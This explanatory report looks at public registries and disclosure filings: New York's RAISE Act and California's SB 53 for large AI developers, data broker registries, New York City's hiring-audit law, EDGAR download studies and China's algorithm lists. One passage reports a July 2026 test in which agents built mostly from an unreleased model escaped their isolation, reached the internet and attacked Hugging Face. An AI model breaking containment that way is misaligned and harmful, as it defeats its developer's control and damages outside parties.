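# Public registries of large AI developers: what mandatory disclosure filings contain and what outsiders can verify from them

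## Registries, filings and the firms they cover

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, bars the largest developers of artificial intelligence models from building, releasing or running those models in the state unless they have filed a statement about themselves with a state office. That office must publish the names of the firms that have filed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that finalized it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

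The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of New York's Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The act sets no date for the first list of names, and there was no sign of one by early December 2026. Evidence on how outsiders use such lists therefore has to come from earlier registries.

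Other states regulate the same firms. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) covers enacted laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, dates from September 2025, and the amended New York act shares most of its definitions and much of its wording. New York adds a registration requirement. Policy analyst Justine Gluck compared the two laws and found no equivalent in California's (*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

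### What a registry can list

A registry is a public authority's record of the firms, models or services that must be registered by law. What it lists determines which companies appear and how many entries each has. Suppose one company has trained three models and sells twenty products built on them. It would have one entry in a registry of firms, three in a registry of models and twenty in a registry of services. A second company that trains no models, but builds a chatbot on one rented from the first, would appear only in the registry of services.

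A state needs a registry of firms to know whom to contact after an accident, whom to bill and whom to sue. It is also fairly cheap to maintain, since companies change less often than their products. But an entry may contain nothing about what the company has built.

A registry of models makes more sense when the concern is what a system can do, because dangerous abilities belong to particular versions of particular models, and one developer may run both a harmless model and a hazardous one. But such a registry needs constant updating and leads to arguments over when a modified model counts as a new one. New York registers firms, but the same arguments arise there because developers must also publish a report for each "substantially modified" model. The act leaves each large developer to explain how it decides when a modification meets that standard.

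Registries of services suit a government that cares mostly about what reaches the public, and only this kind of registry covers companies that offer users models developed by others. China publishes lists of algorithms and AI services, while New York's registry covers only firms.

Filing also differs from publication. Filing a document means giving it to an authority, while publishing it means making it available to anyone, and a firm can do either without the other. Published documents let customers, journalists and researchers compare what a developer has written with what it does, at almost no cost to the state. But no sensible company will publish a description of its own security holes. Confidential filings can give officials that kind of detail, though nobody outside government can check it or see what officials did with it.

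Both laws use both channels. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of California's statute, which opens with a list of findings. One is that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Another is that the government needs incident reports to monitor and respond. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, similarly describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim.

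### The compute test

Whether the New York act covers a firm depends on two numbers. The first is training compute, which measures the size of a training run by counting all the additions and multiplications it takes. During the run, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs, and every adjustment requires arithmetic.

In both states, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second with no loss from working together, would take about 116 days to reach that number. The count includes the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs).

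A frontier developer is a person or firm that has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one. The law covers a firm once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, before there is a finished model to inspect. The definition in the New York State Senate's text of the amended act also depends on the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". A company that downloads another developer's frontier model and tunes it lightly therefore seems to fall outside the law, even though more than 10^26 operations went into the resulting model.

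The law counts the arithmetic used to train a model, known as compute, although the concern is what the model can do. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, describes compute as a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. A developer also plans its computing budget in advance, so it can know before training starts whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not yet exist.

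Outsiders are less able to tell which developers a threshold covers. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, in its annual review of the definitions, to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. Training compute is hard for them to verify because developers often do not report it. Epoch AI had a training-compute value for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. For the rest, anyone without access to the developer's records would have had to rely on the developer's own statement, if it made one, about which side of a threshold it was on.

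A fixed threshold can also become less useful over time, covering models that no longer stand out while missing some that do. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. One firm may account for several of these models. Training methods also improve, so a given level of ability takes fewer operations. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency doubles roughly every 16 months and warns that a static threshold will miss models just as powerful as those it was written for. At that rate, an ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations to produce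 would take about 2.5 × 10^25 four years later, well below the threshold.

Both states have a process for recommending changes to the figure. California's Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. New York's office must include any recommended changes in a yearly report starting in 2028.

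### The revenue test

The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million, from AI or any other source, in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test to SB 53 with the stated aim "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It set the threshold at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York's original act defined large developers by compute. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test. The change narrowed the group of developers that count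 as "large", since a well-funded laboratory with an enormous training run but little revenue may be excluded even if it is as close to the frontier as any other.

Suppose a firm called Oxbow uses 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model in 2026 and another 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. It earns only $150 million from the model that year, but it belongs to a supermarket chain with sales of $9 billion. Oxbow passes both tests, so if it wants to operate the model in New York in 2027, it must file a disclosure statement, pay a share of DIGIT's costs and publish an account of how it handles catastrophic risk.

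Larkfield trains a model of the same size, has revenue of $200 million and has no affiliates. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. It still has to publish a basic report when it releases the model, tell the state about serious incidents, and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to register, so its absence from the published list does not indicate a violation. The clause that lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones covers only large frontier developers, so it does not apply to Larkfield. If Larkfield's revenue passes $500 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer in 2028, even if its model and staff have not changed.

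The compute test comes first, so a company with revenue of $50 billion has no duties under the act if its biggest model took 9 × 10^25 operations. The act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research by the state's accredited universities. California's law has neither limit.

### The documents around the registry

The New York act requires five kinds of document, of which the registration form has the least to do with safety. The other four all concern catastrophic risk or serious incidents, at least for large developers. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,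 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The disclosure statement is a form that gives a large developer's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. A safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes, is a large developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A transparency report accompanies the release of a new or substantially modified model and includes information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. In an internal-use risk summary, a large developer tells the state about catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including unreleased ones. An incident report is a notice to the state of a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control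 over a model that causes injury or death.

They differ in who may read them.

| Document | Who owes it in New York | Where it goes | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | DIGIT; the public sees at least the filer's name |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The developer's website | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The developer's website | Anyone, apart from redactions |
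| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | DIGIT, every three months or on another agreed schedule | Authorized staff, and other government bodies that DIGIT chooses |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | DIGIT, within 72 hours | DIGIT, and other government bodies that it chooses |

The two documents that contain most of the public information about safety are therefore not filings. The act does not require a developer to send its safety framework to DIGIT, though it allows the office to consider adding that requirement by rule. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

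Firms largely decide what goes into the documents they publish. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Gluck likewise found that neither state's law explicitly requires specific tests. Two firms can therefore both comply even if one describes a far more demanding regime than the other.

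The internal-use summaries cover risks that the published documents may cover late or not at all, because laboratories often run their most advanced models in-house before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off the usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Large developers send their summaries of risks from that kind of internal use to DIGIT in confidence, and the act exempts the summaries from New York's public-records law.

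## 2018 to 2025: how earlier public filing lists were used

Data brokers had to put their names on public lists years before AI developers did. California defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. Most of those people have never heard of the company, so they cannot ask it to delete their data until they learn it exists. Vermont passed a law in 2018 requiring brokers to register with the state, and California, Oregon and Texas followed. All four states publish the entries, and researchers, campaigners and reporters have since gone through them name by name.

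### What data brokers file each year

A data broker registering in California gives its name, postal address and website, and a link to the page where people can make requests about their data. It states whether it collects precise location data, reproductive health data or data about minors, and whether certain other privacy laws, such as those on credit reports and health records, apply to it. Since 2026 it must also state whether it sells or shares data with foreign actors, governments, law enforcement or developers of generative AI.

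*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) lists five kinds of request that a broker has to count: to delete a person's data, to reveal what it collects, to reveal what it sells and to whom, to stop selling, and to limit the use of sensitive information. For each kind, the broker reports in its filing how many requests it received, granted and refused, and how long it took to respond. It must also post such figures on its own website by 1 July each year, so an outsider should be able to find the same numbers in both places.

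The annual fee was $6,600 in 2025, and a broker that fails to register risks a fine of $200 a day, according to van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*. There is no fine for leaving the request figures off the website. Brokers fill in the form themselves, and the law does not require outside audits until 2028.

### Matching one list against another

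A registry does not name the firms that should have registered but did not, though comparing two registries can suggest some candidates. In April 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group in San Diego, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties organization, compared the registries of all four states. They used five registries because California's attorney general ran an older one before the California Privacy Protection Agency took over.

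Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), the two groups' letter to the attorney general of Texas, explains the method. Between 4 and 8 April, the groups copied every entry from the five registries and put the fields into a common format. An algorithm then compared business names, email addresses and web domains to find entries that belonged to the same business, and the groups checked the resulting names by hand.

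Comparing names alone would have made many companies seem missing from registries that listed them under a different name or spelling. One company appears as "A Direct Marketing Inc" in Oregon's registry and California's current one, but as "Book Your Data" in California's older one. Vermont's registry lists "Brigthswipe Inc", evidently the Brightswipe Inc that registered in California.

After merging duplicates, the groups counted 750 distinct brokers that had registered in at least one state. Any of these brokers missing from a state's registry was a possible non-filer there.

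| Registry | Brokers found in it | Brokers among the 750 not found in it |
|---|---|---|
| California (current) | 459 | 291 |
| Vermont (current and expired) | 441 | 309 |
| Oregon (current) | 275 | 475 |
| Texas (current) | 226 | 524 |

The last column is 750 minus the column before it, which makes the gaps look more comparable than they are. Vermont keeps expired registrations and marks them as expired, while Texas periodically removes them. A broker that registered in both states in 2024 and then went out of business could therefore count as present in Vermont and missing in Texas. California's figure of 291 also includes brokers that had registered under the attorney general's older system and were not in the new one.

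Differences between the laws account for other gaps. California exempts a broker that has revenue below $25 million, handles the data of fewer than 100,000 Californians and earns less than half its revenue from selling Californians' data. Oregon and Vermont have no minimum size. California, Oregon and Texas exempt businesses covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates credit reports and background checks, but Vermont does not. Birchwood Credit Services and ACUTRAQ Background Screening, two of the 524 brokers missing from Texas, had registered only in Vermont. Judging by their names, they may well be missing because of the credit-reporting exemption.

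The groups did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* gives two innocent explanations: a broker that handles only Texans' data does not have to register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 may have since left the business. Timing also matters, since California's registry gained nearly 100 registrations between the April snapshot and publication.

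Proving that a mismatch is a violation would require knowing how much the broker earns, whose data it holds and whether it sells any. Those facts are mostly in the broker's own records, which a state investigator can demand but a campaigner cannot. The comparison gave officials a shorter list of companies to question. It could not identify brokers that had never registered anywhere, which presumably have the most to hide.

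Both groups asked the states to investigate. The possible penalties were modest. They were $100 a day in Texas and, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's letter to Vermont's attorney general, $50 a day in Vermont, with a cap of $10,000 a year in each state. California's agency has since acted against several unregistered brokers, and in November 2025 it set up a strike force to investigate the industry. But it had already brought a handful of these cases before the comparison came out, so the later cases are weak evidence that the comparison had any effect.

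### Testing every firm on the list

A registry is especially useful to researchers because they can contact every firm on it and report what share complied with the law, instead of choosing well-known companies and hoping they are typical.

Van Kempen's team at the University of California, Irvine contacted the data brokers listed in California's 2024 registry, which had 543 entries. One of the researchers, a California resident, asked each broker for a copy of any personal information it held about them. The team set aside 89 entries, 50 of them duplicates, and analysed the remaining 454. Of these, 195 (43%) never answered the request, although 69 had acknowledged receiving it. Just over half answered within the legal limit of 45 days, and another 5% answered late.

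The true failure rate was probably a little higher. The team had excluded 29 brokers because their websites did not load, their email addresses bounced, they gave no usable contact details or, in one case, they demanded a notarized document. If those 29 count as failures, the rate rises to about 46%. Brokers with a web form replied more often (71.5%) than those that took requests by email (42.4%).

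Most brokers that answered said they had no information about the researcher, and only 22 sent any. Van Kempen and colleagues could not check the denials. One broker's identity quiz included the researcher's exact address among its answer choices, so the company clearly had the address, but it never responded to the request. The test also covered only one person, and brokers may hold more data on other people and treat their requests differently.

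Gueorguieva and colleagues studied brokers without needing replies from them. They visited the websites of all 522 brokers then registered in California, once before the 1 July 2025 deadline for posting request figures and once about six weeks after it. After the deadline, only 9% had posted everything the law requires, and 45% had posted no figures at all. Reporting rose significantly between the two visits, so the deadline did have some effect. Some brokers may just have been late, though they had known of the duty for years.

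Checking whether the posted numbers were right was much harder. The 2025 registry held figures for 2023, while the websites were supposed to show 2024. The agency had also replaced blank answers with zeros, so nobody could tell a broker that had received no requests from one that had skipped the question. A comparison became possible only when the agency released its 2026 registry, which covered 2024. Of the 457 brokers the researchers could match, 27 had filed figures identical to those on their websites. For 77 brokers, the registry figures were lower than those on the website, and for 43.5%, the registry contained a number the researchers had not found on the website.

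Some of these discrepancies may come from late posting or confusion about the rules. Each still shows that at least one of two documents from the same company was incomplete or wrong, which neither document could have shown alone. Outsiders could not tell which one was wrong or what the correct number was, because both came from the broker. Even if the two had matched, the broker could still have miscounted and copied the same mistake into both.

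The team also found brokers with identical or nearly identical privacy policies, none of which named the other brokers as a parent or subsidiary. Some shared contact details or request figures but gave addresses in different states. A registry that lists each legal entity separately can make one business look like several, and the team recommended that brokers file more detail about their corporate structure.

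### Following the links in the registry

The most visible effects came from a seemingly administrative field, the link to each broker's page for privacy requests. In 2025 The Markup, a newsroom that is now part of CalMatters, downloaded California's registry and used those links to start an investigation, described in *How we found data brokers hiding their data deletion instructions*. Its reporters checked the pages' code for a "no-index" instruction, which tells search engines such as Google to leave a page out of their results. Someone searching for a way to delete their data would be unlikely to find a page with that instruction.

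The reporters reviewed the websites of all 499 brokers registered at the time and found the code on 35 of them (7%), according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Some Data Brokers Hid Opt-Out Pages from Search Engines*. The finding was unusually solid for one about corporate conduct because the evidence was public and anyone who could read a little code could repeat the check. The reporters didn't need the brokers' cooperation, and no broker could plausibly deny that the code was there.

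Twelve of the 35 brokers soon stopped hiding their deletion pages from search results. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to five brokers about their practices. Four of them (IQVIA Digital, Comscore, Telesign and 6sense Insights) agreed to make their pages visible, and the fifth, Findem, did so later. The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) reports that only eight of the original 35 were still hiding their pages by May 2026. One of the eight, Fideo, said it hid its form on purpose so that people would reach it through pages with the right instructions.

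This is good evidence that a public list can lead to changes in behaviour, although reporters had to find the problem and a senator had to press the largest companies. It also mattered that the fix was easy, since a broker can delete a line of code in minutes and lose little by it. Not every company that dropped out of the tally had improved. BrightCheck no longer hid its page, but the page was broken and the company had dropped off the state's registry.

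A visible page also doesn't guarantee that the broker deletes anything. A broker can answer a deletion request by writing that the data is gone, and the person who asked gets no proof. Van Kempen's team had chosen to ask for copies of data for that reason.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City, where there was no list

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city did not require employers to register, and it did not collect the audits centrally.

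*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to count the employers that complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They also looked at the employers' profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

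These numbers do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the duty to publish an audit applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could rank applicants with the same software, yet only one would have to publish an audit because the other gave slightly more weight to interviews than to the software's ranking. Each employer decides whether its use of a tool meets the definition, and outsiders cannot see how it decided.

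An employer with no audit on its website might therefore have no such tool, or have one but believe that the law does not apply. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit that its lawyers advised it not to publish, or one on its website that a trained student could not find. Employers may also send notices to candidates by email or post, so a notice missing from the website may still have been given. The study calls this situation, in which outsiders can count only the firms that comply, "null compliance".

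The employers' replies did little to resolve it. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits the students had missed, and one said it avoided using such tools for jobs in New York City. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants, where hiring software could be either more or less common.

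Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but a ratio below 0.8 can attract attention under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law.

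This is probably because employers with poor results didn't publish them, although hiring software in New York could also have been remarkably fair. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers had reason to withhold a bad ratio, since the city could fine them at most $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing the ratio might give evidence to someone preparing a discrimination suit.

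A broker that registers in California in effect concedes that the law covers it, so when Gueorguieva and colleagues found no request figures on a registered broker's website, they could call that a violation. The Cornell students could not say the same when they found no audit on an employer's website, because the employer had made no such concession. If a company is absent from the registry, outsiders again can't tell whether a missing disclosure is a violation, and the same will be true of New York's list of AI developers.

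Weak enforcement made matters worse in New York City. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

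The department otherwise relied on complaints. The comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, and 75% were misdirected and never reached the department. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints as of its publication, but that means very little, because job seekers had trouble learning that a tool was in use, and those who did complain might not have got through. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

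The gap between one problem and 17 is the more useful finding for anyone designing a disclosure law. It suggests that a careful reader could have found possible violations in the published audits, and that the city had not read them carefully.

### Competitors as readers

Companies often object to public filings because their rivals will read them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from EDGAR, the online system where the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes the reports of public companies and large investors. Its servers record each download and the internet address that requested it. Many organizations have their own blocks of addresses, so researchers can often identify which one downloaded a document. They then keep the cases in which the reader and the filer are competitors.

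Flugum, Lee and Souther (2023), in *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, matched searches on EDGAR to the addresses of particular investors. Some of those investors persistently downloaded information about a particular activist's targets in the days before the activist filed the form disclosing its stake. The pattern suggested a network in which activists tipped off other investors. The study covered investors rather than rival businesses, but it showed that download records can reveal an interest that the person downloading had not announced.

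*Information flows among rivals and corporate investment* (Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock, 2020) linked the information that flows between competing companies to how those companies invest. If managers use a competitor's filings when deciding where to invest, mandatory disclosure puts the company that files at a disadvantage, even when the filing is entirely true and harmless to the public.

In *Copycat Skills and Disclosure Costs*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit to readers by tracking investment companies that viewed other investment companies' filings on EDGAR and then imitated their trades. The trades the copycats chose outperformed the other trades in the same filings by 5.5% a year, so they were choosing well from what they read. The most successful copycats tended to be sophisticated investors that did a lot of research.

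All these studies share some weaknesses. A server log records an address but doesn't show who was at the computer or what they wanted. An employee who reads a rival's report at home, or gets it from a law firm or data vendor, will not appear under the company's name. Cause is also hard to separate from coincidence. A company that plans to expand has reason both to study its competitors and to spend money, so its downloads and investment may rise together even if nothing in the filings influenced the decision.

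The EDGAR results are a poor guide to what a competitor would gain from a registry of AI developers. An investment company's filing can list the shares it has bought, and a rival can copy the investment by buying the same shares the same day. The ownership and contact details in New York's disclosure statement would not help anyone train a better model. The safety frameworks and transparency reports would interest a rival more, but the developers that post them hold the download records, so outside researchers would need their help to repeat the EDGAR studies.

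## 2022 to 2026: China's public lists of algorithms and AI services

China created the first large public registries to cover AI developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, began publishing lists of recommendation algorithms in 2022 and has since added lists of "deep synthesis" algorithms and generative AI services. The lists include entries from large internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and from DeepSeek, the start-up whose model surprised foreign observers in early 2025 by matching leading Western ones.

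### Who has to file, and when

A recommendation algorithm chooses what to show a user, such as the next video in a feed or the results of a search. China's rules on these algorithms, in force since March 2022, also cover algorithms that dispatch workers or generate content, according to *A Full Overview of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun. Only algorithms with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" need a filing, which roughly means those that could influence what many people think or get them to act together.

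The provider has ten working days after the service starts to file, so people are already using the algorithm when the CAC receives the form. The Guangzhou industry bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration* lists what goes into the online system: the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes for its public entry. Providers must update the filing when its information changes and cancel it when the service closes.

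Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. The CAC's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis in Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. They require both the provider of such a service and the company that supplies its technology to file if the public-opinion test applies, as Xie and colleagues explain. A video app with an AI dubbing feature and the company behind its voice model might therefore have separate entries. Both follow the 2022 procedures for filing, changes and cancellations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. The seventh batch, which the CAC released in August 2024, added 487 algorithms.

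The CAC and six other government bodies then issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers that meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, according to *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023). A company applies to its local CAC office, which forwards the application to the national CAC for final approval. The tool appears on the public list only after that approval, according to *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a WIRED article excerpted by the site Briefly.

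Many apps have no model of their own and call someone else's through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. If the CAC has already accepted the model, the app needs only a registration with the local office. The Beijing CAC office's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services* (2026) describes this registration as what allows an app to go online, and it added 106 of them as of 19 November 2026. (National "filing" and local "registration" are separate procedures, though English-language reports often use the words interchangeably.)

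The newer system is much closer to a licence. Under the 2022 rules, a company told the regulator about a service that was already running, whereas a generative AI service has to pass a check before it launches. The check may depend on when and where a company applied, so two services on the same list may have passed quite different tests. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews from April to June 2024, found the procedures poorly formalized and constantly changing, and its sources sometimes contradicted one another.

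### The public page and the confidential file

The CAC listed its first thirty recommendation algorithms in August 2022. The public filings were usually a single page each, with six short answers under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, worked out how much of a filing the public never sees. They judged that the public answers contained almost no meaningful detail.

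Their example was the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network. According to its filing, the algorithm adds together a topic's search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Suppose a topic has scores of 40, 30 and 30, and a coefficient of 1.5. Its final score is 150. If that score falls to 100 the next day, people may have lost interest in the topic, or Weibo may have cut the coefficient to 1. An outsider without Weibo's data can't tell which happened. Sheehan and Du thought someone who knew nothing about this particular algorithm could have guessed the description.

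Screenshots in the user manual that companies download before filing showed several parts of the form that were missing from the public pages.

| Subject | Public page | File held by the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| How the algorithm works | Short, general description | Further sections, including one titled "Algorithm Strategy" |
| Training data | Not published | Name of every open-source and self-built dataset, with its source |
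| Personal data | Not published | Whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information |
| Security | Not published | The company's "Algorithm Security Self-Assessment", as a PDF |

The self-assessment is the document most likely to contain evidence about safety, and outsiders know least about it. The manual did not define security or list the required contents, so Sheehan and Du could not tell whether the assessments were cursory or thorough. They thought the assessments might deal with control over public expression, given the purpose of the rules, but might also cover misuse of generative models or attacks designed to make an algorithm fail.

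The manual also showed that the CAC got the company's account of its algorithm. Registration apparently did not give the Chinese government access to the algorithm or its code, contrary to an earlier belief. The CAC may also have struggled to judge the company's account. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to officials.

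A system with separate public and confidential filings leaves the state to assess risk. Sheehan and Du contrast it with model cards, short documents in which many developers describe a model's uses, limits and performance, sometimes including how well it works for different groups of people. Model cards are meant to let outsiders judge the model too, whereas China's public pages give them little information for doing so.

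### Apple's entry, field by field

On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that it had accepted filings for seven generative AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence. The notice appears in Xinhua's *Seven On-Device Generative AI Services for Phones Complete Filing* (2026). These were the first filings the regulator had published for models that run on the phone itself, according to Caixin's *Apple Intelligence and Six Other On-Device Phone Models Complete Filing* (2026).

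The service's name is "Apple 智能", the Chinese form of Apple Intelligence, a brand for a bundle of features. The name doesn't identify the models behind them.

The filer is Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) Co., Ltd., according to *Seven On-Device Phone Models Pass Filing, Apple Intelligence Among Them* (Li, 2026). This field identifies a legal entity that Chinese officials can hold responsible, which need not be the one that built the technology. Here, much of the technology apparently came from elsewhere. Alibaba told reporters that its Qwen model would be integrated into Apple Intelligence in China. Unnamed sources said that Baidu, the search company, was working on a search feature for it, according to *Seven Phone Models Obtain Filing; Companies Respond* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

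The filing gives Apple's phones as the scenario of use, a field that limits what the filing covers. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) reported that Apple extended the registration to the iPad and the Mac in November 2026. Evidently, a filing may need an update when the same service is put on a new kind of device.

None of these fields shows whether anyone can use the service. Many observers took the July notice to mean that Apple would launch soon, and Sellers (2026), in *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*, relayed a Reuters report that it paved the way for a rollout. But an industry source told Chen and colleagues that completing a filing does not mean a feature is open to users. According to Radar Digital's *Apple Intelligence expands registration to iPad and Mac in China* (2026), the Shanghai authority also gave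 no launch date when it confirmed the two new device types.

Filing numbers can contain a little more information. The one for a model behind Alibaba's logistics business, "ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116", gives the province, the Chinese for "Cainiao logistics large model" and what looks like a date, 16 January 2024. The CAC now tells providers to display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either prominently in the app or on its product page. Customers can look up the number, and a missing or invented one is a warning sign, but a matching number doesn't prove that the app is running the named model.

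### 1,245 services, and what the total leaves out

The lists have grown quickly. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 apps or features had completed local registration, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026), dated 20 November.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
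|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The December figures are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the August figures are from Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026). CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) reports 346 national filings as of 31 March 2025.

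These totals count completed filings, which may not equal the number of services in operation. The CAC added 133 services in September and October 2026, and the total rose by exactly that number, from 1,112 to 1,245. Either no filed service closed in those two months or, more likely, the CAC doesn't subtract closed services. Vermont's practice of keeping expired data brokers on its registry had a similar effect.

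The notice for those two months also recorded one change to an existing filing. With over a thousand services on file, developers surely altered more than one in that time. Most alterations probably don't count as changes to the filing, and some companies may fail to report those that do, so an entry doesn't reliably show which version of a model the public is using.

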